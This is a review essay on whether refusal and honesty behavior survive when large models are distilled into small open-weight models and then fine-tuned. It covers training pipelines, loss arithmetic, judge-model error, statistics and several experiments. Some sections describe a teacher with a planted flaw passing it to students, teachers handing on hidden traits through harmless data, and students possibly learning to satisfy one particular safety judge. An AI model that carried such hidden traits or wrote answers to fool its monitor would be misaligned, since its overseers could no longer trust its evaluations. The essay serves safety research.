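# Whether Safety Behavior Survives Distillation and Fine-Tuning into Smaller Open Models

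## How small models are made from large ones, and how their safety is measured

A small open language model typically has between half a billion and ten billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can download one, run it on a single graphics card and train it further. Developers often make such models by distillation, in which a large model (the teacher) answers many prompts and a smaller one (the student) learns to reproduce the answers. Whoever deploys the student may then train it again on data such as customer-service transcripts or medical notes. The teacher has usually been trained extensively to decline dangerous requests and to admit what it does not know. Neither distillation nor the later training is meant to teach this behavior, so only experiments can show whether it survives.

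Refusal means declining a request, whether or not declining is right. Harmlessness is broader and means not producing content that causes harm or helps someone cause it, whether the model refuses or answers safely. Honesty here means saying only what the model has grounds for, with appropriate confidence, and admitting when it doesn't know. A model can easily do well on one of these and badly on another, for example by refusing every request for help making a weapon but still inventing court cases.

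### How a chat model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Most developers keep the details of the later stages private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its Olmo 3 family along with the final weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*), which makes these models a useful example.

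Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, came later. It trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, so that the model learns to answer a prompt instead of just continuing the text. The instruction-tuning mix for the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, had about 2.15 million prompts. Roughly 110,000 of them (5%) came from three safety collections, and the model learns to refuse from examples like these, much as it learns to write Python from examples of code.

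Preference training follows. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores to update the language model's weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. For refusal training, the pairs can come from the model's own output. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, the model wrote three answers to each harmful prompt. When these included both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal became the preferred answer.

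Preference training can make a model refuse fewer harmless prompts while it continues to refuse harmful ones. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that learned to refuse harmful prompts in Hausa. After instruction tuning on the smaller of two datasets, it refused all the harmful prompts but also 40.5% of the harmless ones. Adding direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced refusals of harmless prompts to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt.

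Many pipelines end with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. At this stage, Olmo 3's reasoning version was trained on about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety domain.

In Olmo 3 7B, instruction tuning produced nearly all of the safety gain, and later stages reversed some of it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's released checkpoints stage by stage. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, 39.0% of the base model's answers were unsafe, against 3.0% after instruction tuning. The rate rose again after DPO and was 3.9% for the final chat model. On another benchmark, AILuminate, the rates for the base, instruction-tuned and final models were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. The developers' own safety score for the same models,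 where higher is safer, was 89.5 after instruction tuning, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 at the end. DPO thus made the model less safe on SORRY-Bench but slightly safer on the developers' score, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences in this field.

Pretraining data also affects how well refusal survives later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares copies of a model whose last 500 million tokens of pretraining were either ordinary web text or safety text. The copy trained on safety text lost less refusal during later preference training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though it did not start out uniformly better at refusing.

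Olmo 3 also shows how hard it has become to separate ordinary training from distillation, since much of what this small model learned about refusing came from other models. DeepSeek R1, a far larger model, generated the reasoning and answers for the safety prompts used to train the reasoning version. For the chat version, the team replaced old answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Many of the preferred answers in the DPO pairs came from Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones came from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B.

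Honesty has no training stage of its own. The Olmo 3 data tables have a heading for safety but none for honesty, so anything the model learns about admitting ignorance presumably comes from how the example answers handle it. Testing honesty also requires different tools, especially measures of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

### Three kinds of distillation

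What a student can learn depends on how much of the teacher its developer can get at.

Response-based distillation uses only the text of the teacher's answers, so it works through an API, the interface through which a provider sells access to a hosted model. Technically, it is instruction tuning on answers written by a model.

Logit-based distillation trains the student to match the teacher's full probability distribution for the next token at each position, including the less likely tokens. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into these probabilities. The developer must be able to read the teacher's scores, and in the standard form both models must share a vocabulary. Developers can also truncate the distribution to the most likely tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a one-billion-parameter model, describes training on the teacher's top 32 log-probabilities at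 each position.

In both methods, the student usually trains on text it didn't write, but once deployed it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this concern to older work on imitation learning, where a small error rate ε can, in the worst case, lead to a total error on the order of εT² over T steps. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers and using the teacher's probabilities to correct them token by token.

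This could matter a good deal for refusal. A teacher that reliably refuses never continues from an opening like "Sure, here is how", so its answers can't teach a student to back out of one. On-policy training can teach this, but it is less certain how well, since Song and Zheng also cite evidence from mathematics that a teacher's accuracy falls as the student's opening gets longer.

Logit-based training often combines the teacher's probabilities with a reference text. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, write the combination in its usual form:

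L = (1 − α)·L_CE + α·L_KD

L is the loss, which training minimizes. L_CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the student gives high probability to the reference text in the dataset. L_KD is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. The weight α ranges from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 1 (pure imitation of the teacher), and Budathoki and colleagues set it to 0.5. The forward KL divergence at a single position is the sum over the vocabulary of p(a)·ln[p(a)/q(a)], where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and q(a) is the student's.

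Take a harmful prompt, and pretend that only two first tokens are possible, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer. The teacher gives refusing 0.9 and complying 0.1. The student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then

0.9·ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23

and the divergence reaches zero only when the student's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 as well. Some methods use the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two models' roles and comes to about 0.31 here. It penalizes the student for putting probability where the teacher puts little, so the student's 0.4 on complying weighs more heavily.

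The cross-entropy half of the loss can push the student toward complying if the reference answer in the dataset complies. At α = 0.5, the student with the lowest loss then assigns a probability of 0.55 to complying and 0.45 to refusing, halfway between the dataset and the teacher. The calculation also assumes that the training data includes a harmful prompt. For a request for a pancake recipe, the teacher's probability of refusing is close to zero, and a student can match it perfectly without learning anything about requests for explosives.

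### What happens after the download

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. It is benign when the data contain nothing harmful and nobody intends to weaken the safeguards. Updating every parameter takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by keeping the original weights fixed, training two thin matrices beside each large one, and adding their product to it. At rank 8, the setting in Budathoki and colleagues' experiments, LoRA trains about 65,500 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 0.4% as many as the matrix's 16.8 million entries.

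A chat model also takes its input in a fixed layout, the chat template, in which special tokens mark the user's and the assistant's turns. Budathoki and colleagues suspect that a model's learned refusal behavior depends partly on these tokens, so training with or without them could change how much of that behavior remains.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and retrain. Olmo 3's training data are public too. Users reach a hosted model through its provider, which usually adds filters such as a guard model, a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs. A downloaded model has no such filter unless its new owner installs one. Any safety behavior it has comes from its weights, which the new owner can change.

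### Three questions that often pass for one

"Does distillation preserve safety?" sounds like a single question, but it runs together at least these:

1. Does the teacher's safety behavior enter the student?
2. Does the safety behavior that the student already had survive distillation?
3. Does whatever remains survive the next owner's fine-tuning?

The clearest way to test whether a teacher's safety behavior transfers to a student is to start with a student that has none of its own, such as a base model, and compare it with the teacher after distillation. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, raises a concern about this kind of transfer. In what the Forum calls adversarial distillation, someone collects a hosted model's answers, often against its terms of use, and obtains its capabilities without necessarily obtaining its safety measures.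 This is plausible, particularly if the prompts are all mathematics and code, where refusals are rare, but the brief contains no measurements.

Budathoki and colleagues instead studied whether a student keeps the safety it already has. Their students were finished chat models that had already had safety training (for instance, Llama 3.2 3B learning from Llama 3.1 8B). They trained each student on harmless instructions and compared it with the same model before that training. A rise in unsafe answers in such an experiment would not show that refusals cannot pass from teacher to student, because the data gave the teacher little reason to refuse.

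Fine-tuning a released student model doesn't require a teacher, and the baseline for measuring changes in safety is that model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data is harmless, partly because safety training tends to act mainly on the first tokens of an answer.

Distillation with the same teacher and method can make a base model safer and a safety-trained chat model less safe. Distinguishing between these two starting points resolves some apparent contradictions.

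### Scoring an answer as safe or unsafe

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get an unsafe answer. Despite the word "attack", many of these prompts are plain requests with no trickery. They come from benchmarks such as AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench.

An attack success rate depends on the test as much as on the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and estimate it validly, and that published comparisons often fail one of these conditions. For example, a model that gives an unsafe answer 5% of the time scores 5% if each prompt gets one try, but about 40% if each prompt gets ten independent tries and counts as broken when any of them succeeds.

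Missing answers also affect the measured rate of unsafe responses. Latif and colleagues found that VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, produced a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate prompts, and that 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7% without any change in the model's behavior. Evaluators of reasoning models also have to decide whether to score the visible reasoning, which can contain harmful help even when the model refuses in its final answer. Latif and colleagues therefore report one rate for final answers alone and another that counts a response as unsafe if either part is.

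A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a sensible evaluation also measures over-refusal, or how often the model declines harmless requests. The standard test is XSTest. *TERM* (2026) describes its harmless part as 250 prompts that resemble unsafe ones because they use sensitive words or ambiguous phrasing. Definitions of over-refusal vary too, and *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) counts unhelpful answers along with outright refusals. The Hausa model refused every harmful prompt both before and after DPO, so only the harmless prompts revealed that one version was far more usable than the other.

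Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers generally use a judge model to label them, but the judge also makes mistakes. For *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio input, people labeled 500 answers without seeing the judge's labels. The judge agreed with them on 90.8% of the answers. It caught 183 of the 186 answers they marked unsafe, but it also flagged 43 of the 314 they considered safe.

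It is less respectable for a model that is mostly safe. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the arithmetic, which carries over directly to unsafe answers. Let θ be the true unsafe rate, s the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and c the share of safe answers that it passes. The expected reported rate is then

s·θ + (1 − c)·(1 − θ)

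With the *SARSteer* figures, s is 0.984 and c is 0.863. A model with a true failure rate of 5% would have a reported rate of about 18%, and nearly three quarters of the reported failures would be false alarms. Solving the formula for θ gives the corrected rate, θ = (reported rate + c − 1)/(s + c − 1). This correction requires a sample of human labels to estimate s and c, and the uncertainty in those estimates widens the error bars.

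Comparing a model before and after training with the same judge is safer. If the judge errs equally often on both versions, the measured difference shrinks (by about 15% in this example) but keeps its direction. Budathoki and colleagues rely on roughly this reasoning when they hold the judge fixed within each benchmark. But the error rates may differ, because distillation and fine-tuning change how a model writes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming equal error rates without checking, and shows that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can make the wrong one look better. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked judges against more than 6,000 human labels, found that they performed close to chance in adversarial tests and that their accuracy varied across models and attacks. Its sample contained only answers that one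 judge had already flagged as harmful, so it overrepresents cases that are much harder to label than a curt refusal of a plain request.

### How little a hundred prompts settle

Even if the judge grades every answer correctly, the measured unsafe rate still has sampling error. If a model gives 5 unsafe answers to 100 harmful prompts, the textbook 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.7% to 9.3%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show by simulation that such intervals are too optimistic on small tests. At 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. With no unsafe answers, the textbook interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to be perfectly safe.

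Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on Wilson for yes-or-no scores. For an observed rate r on n prompts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[r + z²/2n ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a model gives unsafe answers to 5 of 100 test prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true unsafe-answer rate is roughly 2% to 11%, so the highest rate compatible with the result is about five times the lowest. For 0 in 100, the upper limit is 3.7%. If fine-tuning then doubles the count from 5 to 10, the new interval is about 5.5% to 17%, which overlaps the old one so much that chance remains a reasonable explanation for the increase. Testing 1,000 prompts and finding 50 unsafe answers would narrow the interval to between 3.8% and 6.5%.

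Comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts, prompt by prompt, is usually more precise because it removes the differences in difficulty between prompts. Results can still vary between evaluations. Latif and colleagues evaluated the same trained models twice under matching recorded settings, and one model was 3.0 points less safe than its starting point in one evaluation and 5.5 points safer in the other. They then averaged eight answers per prompt. Their intervals still describe particular checkpoints, each from a single training run, and training again on the same data could give a different result.

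## Controlled distillation experiments on refusal and harmlessness

What a student learns about refusing depends heavily on which of the teacher's answers it trains on. The four main experiments used, respectively, refusals, refusals with written reasoning, answers to harmless instructions, and answers to medical exam questions. The students in the first three were finished chat models that already refused some requests, so training could weaken that behavior. The student trained on medical answers started as a base model.

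### Training on refusals

The most direct way to pass on refusals is to collect them from a safe teacher and train the student on them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues did this with OpenAI's hosted reasoning model o1-mini in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026). They sent it about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and used LoRA to train three chat models on the text of its answers. They tested the students on 3,150 harmful prompts from a different collection, MultiJail, with GPT-4o as the judge. Six of the ten test languages, including Korean and Swahili, were not in the training data.

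o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. None of the students moved toward that figure when trained on all its answers. The table gives their unsafe answers on MultiJail and their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, both in percent. "Simple refusals" refers to a second round of training on a filtered part of the data.

| Student | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, all answers | Unsafe, simple refusals | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, all answers | GSM8K, simple refusals |
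|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

Zhang and colleagues trained each student on the full data four or five times with different random seeds. The Gemma figure in the table is the highest of its five runs, which averaged 19.7%. Qwen averaged 8.6%. The rises for Gemma and Qwen are too large to attribute to chance, but Llama's is not. Three of Llama's four runs ended slightly below the starting rate. This was hardly an improvement, because the share of safe answers in those runs also fell, from 77% to about 71%, as more answers became irrelevant or garbled. The judge counts such answers as invalid, neither safe nor unsafe.

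Invalid answers also complicate the result for Qwen. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid. Training cut that share by roughly ten points, and the share of unsafe Swahili answers rose by about as much. The student had become better at Swahili, and some of what it could now write was harmful. Since Swahili makes up a tenth of the test, this accounts for perhaps one point of Qwen's overall 2.6-point rise.

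No such explanation applies to Gemma, whose unsafe rate rose from 2.9% to 16.9% even in the group of well-resourced languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). LoRA doesn't explain the increase either, since training all of Gemma's parameters gave 19.8%. The rate also rose in larger students, from 3.2% to 11.6% in Llama 2 13B, from 4.8% to 11.6% in Gemma 3 12B, and from 6.9% to 7.7% in Qwen3 14B. The Qwen3 difference is about 27 prompts and could well be chance.

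Of the six students, those that were safest before training lost the most safety. The three that started at 5.0% or below rose by 7 to 17 points, while the three that started higher rose by less than 3. Training may replace a student's own way of refusing with a rougher copy of the teacher's, so a student that already refuses well has more to lose. Model family could also explain the difference, since both Gemma models are among the three that started lowest.

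#### Boundary answers

Zhang and colleagues had another model sort the 28,190 o1-mini answers used for training. It classed 57.2% as simple refusals, 33.1% as boundary answers and 9.7% as neither. They call an answer a boundary answer if it is technically safe but comes close to harmful content, typically by discussing a sensitive topic at length.

One example suggests how such answers might cause harm. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned motorways and employment but insisted throughout that these could not be separated from a genocidal ideology. The distilled Gemma copied the form of a nuanced answer without the care that kept the original safe. It began with a similar condemnation, but then listed Hitler's ideas, including antisemitism, and described how they had appealed to parts of German society.

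When Zhang and colleagues retrained the students only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they had started. Gemma improved on its first result but still gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as it had before any distillation.

This is good evidence that cleaning the data helps, but weaker evidence that removing boundary answers in particular does. The filter also removed the answers classed as "neither", which include any in which o1-mini complied with the harmful request. Training on compliant answers can make a model less safe, so removing them could account for part of the improvement. The 43% reduction in dataset size could also have contributed. Separating these explanations would require one run that drops only the "neither" class and another that drops 12,000 answers at random.

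The mathematics scores fell by 5 to 8 points in the first round, and filtering made little difference to them. This loss is a safety tax, but the students did not become safer in that round. The scores also count against another explanation that Zhang and colleagues offer, catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases what a model knew before. Llama lost slightly more mathematics ability in the second round than in the first, yet its unsafe rate fell by more than half. Forgetting therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the behavior that the new data taught must matter too. Zhang and colleagues did not test over-refusal, so it is unknown how many harmless requests the safer students decline.

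### Refusals with the reasoning behind them

A plain refusal does not show the student why the request was unacceptable. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed for its own reasoning models, is meant to teach the reason as well. The teacher receives a prompt and a written safety policy for that kind of request, reasons about how the policy applies, and then answers. A judge model discards the unsafe answers. The student trains on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer but never sees the policy, so it has to learn to recall the rules and apply them.

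*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tried every combination of seven teachers (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) and six students (0.5 to 14 billion), so some students were much larger than their teachers. The prompts came from a collection of about 41,000, some harmful and some harmless. The table shows, for four of the teachers, the percentage of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, a test of 2,000 prompts that mostly disguise a harmful request. The R1 teachers were themselves distilled from DeepSeek R1.

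| Student | Before | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | R1-Distill-Llama 70B | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.1 | 14.4 | 11.6 | 13.7 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.7 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 47.3 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.1 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 18.8 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.8 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 28.6 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.4 | 22.2 | 9.8 | 19.3 | 54.2 |

Most students became safer. Pathmanathan and Huang give scores from before training for these five students, and the unsafe rate fell in 78 of 105 comparisons across seven teachers and three tests. That is a much better record than o1-mini's students had, but four of the five started with high unsafe rates, which left plenty of room to improve. Llama 3.2 1B, the safest at the start on all three tests, got worse on WildJailbreak with six of the seven teachers. This again fits the idea that the training replaces whatever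 behavior was there before with a new one of middling quality.

A safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Larger teachers gave fewer unsafe answers to the training prompts, yet Llama 3.2 1B was safest with an 8B teacher and least safe with a 70B teacher from the same family. The 8B teacher's student was not safer merely because it had become incapable, since the two students had similar scores in mathematics (31.8% and 35.1%) and on general-knowledge questions (38.9% and 42.3%). Pathmanathan and Huang call this mismatch an alignment gap and have no explanation for why particular teacher-student pairs work badly.

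QwQ 32B was a poor teacher for almost every student model. It tends to write very long reasoning, and the tests cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, so some of its students' answers may have ended before reaching a refusal. The students' math scores give this some support, since Qwen2.5 1.5B solved only 5.7% of the GSM8K problems after learning from QwQ, compared with 43.7% after learning from another 32B teacher. But Qwen2.5 14B's unsafe rate rose sharply even though it still solved 67.8% of the problems after learning from QwQ.

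Students of the smallest teacher seem surprisingly safe, but they also lost a lot of ability. Qwen2.5 14B scored 44.2% in mathematics after learning from the 1.5B teacher and 87.1% after learning from a 32B teacher. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, it scored 27.4% with the 1.5B teacher, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 75.3% with the 32B teacher. Such students may seem safe partly because they cannot give useful answers at all.

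Even the successful students refused unreliably. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers per prompt and found that many prompts whose first answer was unsafe got safe answers more than half the time. Further reinforcement learning, with a judge model's verdict as the reward, didn't always fix this. With the 8B Llama as teacher, it lowered the WildJailbreak rate of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 26.5% to 10.2%, but raised that of Llama 3.2 1B from 11.0%, that student's best result, to 34.1%.

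Whether a given teacher appears to make a given student safer can depend on the test. With the 70B teacher, Qwen2.5 7B became slightly less safe on WildJailbreak, but when another model repeatedly reworded harmful requests to get past it, its failure rate fell from 68% before training to 18% after. Llama Guard both filtered the training answers and scored the tests, so students may have learned to write answers that Llama Guard in particular accepts. As with o1-mini's students, the tests did not measure over-refusal.

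### Harmless instructions and the chat template

A developer may train a small model to be capable without ever using harmful prompts. Budathoki and colleagues studied this case using their three pairs of chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and about 11,400 everyday instructions from the public Dolly dataset. They trained one version of each student with the model's chat template and another on the same text without the special tokens. They then ran the safety tests on both versions with the chat template in place, as it normally would be in deployment.

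Safety often fell sharply when training included the template. Gemma 2 2B's rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0% to 51.4%. On HarmBench, the rate rose from 12.2% to 39.8% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 17.7% to 30.8% for Qwen2.5 3B. Without the template, the rates after training were 19.2% for Gemma, 29.8% for Llama and 17.8% for Qwen, so Gemma and Qwen stayed close to their starting rates.

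Llama's 29.8% without the template is probably an outlier. Budathoki and colleagues also trained the students with reverse KL divergence and with a mixture of forward and reverse KL. Both times, Llama scored about 12.5% without the template, close to its starting rate, and about 26.5% with it. The damage with the template therefore appears under all three training methods, while the apparent damage without it depends on one run.

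#### Whose template matters?

In logit-based distillation, the teacher processes each training example too, with or without its own chat template. Budathoki and colleagues tested Llama and Gemma with all four combinations of teacher and student templates on or off, and concluded that the student's template is the main cause of the loss of safety. Their numbers don't support this very well. The table shows how much the share of unsafe answers changed after distillation, in percentage points.

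| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No template | No template | +0.6 | +17.6 | +3.1 | +2.7 |
| No template | Template | −0.4 | −0.7 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Template | No template | +1.6 | +1.3 | +2.3 | +1.2 |
| Template | Template | +4.1 | +27.6 | +35.3 | +8.0 |

Apart from the suspicious Llama figure in the first row, the large losses appear only when both models use the template. Budathoki and colleagues say this too, but a few lines earlier they name the student's template as the dominant factor, and the two statements are hard to reconcile. If the student's template were the main cause, the third row should resemble the fourth, but its rises are only one or two points, and for Gemma they are smaller than the rises with no template at all.

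The third row is surprising because half of its training loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's reference answers, in the chat template. That fine-tuning alone, with no teacher, raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate to 53.2%. Adding the probabilities of a teacher that read the text without its template brought the rate down to 18.3%. Those probabilities may hold the student close to its original behavior, or they may merely conflict with the other half of the loss, so that the student learns little of anything. Usefulness scores for the mismatched students would help decide between these explanations, but Budathoki and colleagues report only safety.

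The results are also harder to interpret because the teachers may have been fine-tuned themselves. They are listed as fine-tuned in a breakdown of the usefulness scores, and they score well above the original chat models. If they were trained on Dolly in the chat template, they would also have lost some refusals. Gemma 2 9B, the teacher in the Gemma pair, went from 12.1% to 46.4% on SORRY-Bench after this kind of training. Experiments with deliberately altered teachers can test whether such a change passes to a student through harmless text.

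#### Does leaving out the template protect a model?

Budathoki and colleagues suggest training without the template and deploying with it. This may be sensible for someone who controls the deployment, but it partly hides the damage. When they ran SORRY-Bench without the template, all the students trained without it were considerably less safe than the original models. Llama went from 35.2% to 50.6%, Gemma from 19.9% to 41.0% and Qwen from 44.9% to 57.7%. The loss of safety seems largely confined to the format used in training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the template, so the protection works only if users follow the intended format.

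Training without the template also reduces the gain in usefulness, which Budathoki and colleagues measure by how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Gemma's score rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the template and only to 23.6 without it. Using the template for half of the examples raised the score to 29.6, more than nine tenths of the full gain. The SORRY-Bench rate rose to 38.9%, an increase roughly two thirds as large as with the template throughout. Mixing the formats is therefore a better tradeoff than always using the template, at least by this crude measure of usefulness, but it still weakens refusal considerably.

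### A student trained on medical exam questions

All these students had safety training before the experiment. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had no safety training. They collected answers to medical questions from Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and trained the student on 25,000 of them at an estimated cost of $12. The questions were ordinary questions from medical question-answering datasets, so the answers contained essentially no refusals for the student to copy.

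The test consisted of 50 handwritten requests for dangerous or unethical medical help. The student gave unsafe answers to 43 of them (86%), the teacher to 33 (66%) and the untrained base model to 23 (46%). Fifty prompts is a very small sample, but comparing the models prompt by prompt gives stronger evidence than the percentages alone. The student and teacher received different verdicts on ten prompts, and the student's answer was the unsafe one in all ten. If each model had been equally likely to give the unsafe answer on those prompts, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 500 tries. On 5,000 machine-written prompts, the rates of unsafe answers were 65% for the student, 49% for the teacher and 48% for the base model.

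Jahan and Sun conclude that medical ability passes to the student while safety does not. Safety did not pass to their student, but the teacher, Meditron, had little to pass on. It failed on 66% of the test prompts, so the experiment can't show whether good refusals would have survived distillation. Even the 66% is uncertain, because by another of their measures Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the prompts and otherwise abstained. Unless abstentions can be harmful, the judge must have flagged many answers that were refusals or warnings.

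The first half is less well supported than it sounds. Jahan and Sun compared the models' answers to harmless medical questions but did not measure how many were correct. On a common measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, the student's answers scored 0.42 against the teacher's, while the untrained base model's scored 0.50. On another measure the student was slightly closer to the teacher than the base model, but neither figure suggests a faithful copy.

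The rise from 46% to 86% is at least as consistent with the student having learned to answer questions in general. A base model often fails to answer at all, which keeps some of its output harmless. After training on thousands of questions and answers, it responds to whatever it is asked, and nothing in this dataset taught it to refuse. The amount of training may matter, as the student gave unsafe answers to 76% of the prompts after 5,000 examples and 86% after 10,000. If this explanation is right, medical answers written by doctors would have had much the same effect as Meditron's. Jahan and Sun did not train a student on doctors' answers for comparison, so the experiment shows that a student without refusals in its data is unsafe, but not how much the teacher contributed.

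### Text or probabilities

There is little evidence on whether logit-based or response-based distillation passes on more of the teacher's caution. If anything, it suggests that logit-based distillation passes on less.

The most direct comparison is in an anonymous conference submission known only through Zhang and colleagues' description. They report that the submission found both kinds of distillation made students less safe, and that logit-based distillation reduced safety more. They give the difference as 50% but don't say whether this is a relative difference or percentage points. They couldn't run the comparison themselves because OpenAI does not provide o1-mini's token probabilities.

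*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) studies students distilled from a teacher with a deliberately planted flaw. The flaw appeared somewhat more often in students that learned from the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position than in students that learned from its text, by 4.2% in one setting. The likely tokens give a student more information about the teacher than the text alone does, including information about its flaws.

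Budathoki and colleagues come closest to a controlled test on ordinary chat models, since they trained the same students with and without the teacher's probabilities. With the chat template, SORRY-Bench rates after plain fine-tuning were 28.7% for Llama, 53.2% for Gemma and 41.7% for Qwen. Adding the teacher's probabilities gave 30.9%, 51.4% and 41.0%. On HarmBench, unsafe rates were higher with the teacher's probabilities than without them for Llama (39.8% against 22.5%) and Gemma (19.6% against 13.3%), but not for Qwen. The plain fine-tuning used the dataset's reference answers rather than the teacher's, so this isn't quite a comparison of response-based with logit-based distillation. The results still suggest that much of the damage in their experiment would have occurred without a teacher, simply from training a chat model on harmless examples.

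## Experiments on whether unrelated data carry a teacher's traits

Budathoki and colleagues' Gemma teacher may have lost some of its refusals before distillation, which used only everyday instructions. Experiments with deliberately altered teachers show that a loss like this can pass to a student through harmless answers, at least when teacher and student are copies of the same model.

### Owls in lists of numbers

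Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in July 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published a version in 2026. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A typical request, quoted in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), gives five three-digit numbers and asks for up to ten more and nothing else. Cloud, Le and colleagues discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the teacher's base model, on the remaining lists. They told the student nothing about owls, but it often came to prefer them.

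Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues found the effect with computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers, and with teachers that had acquired the preference through fine-tuning. A teacher could also pass on generally bad behavior, not only a preference for an animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the original experiments found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open-weight Qwen2.5 7B.

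Filtering training text by its content offers little protection against students picking up a teacher's traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students trained on a biased teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference.

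How much of a teacher's trait passes to a student depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. A student that updated all its parameters named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, while one trained with LoRA at rank 1 did so 87% of the time. For each setting they picked the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so these figures are closer to upper limits than to typical values. Still, it is awkward that transfer was strongest with the method that trains the fewest parameters, which one might expect to change a model least.

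### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem's core as a statement about a single small training step.

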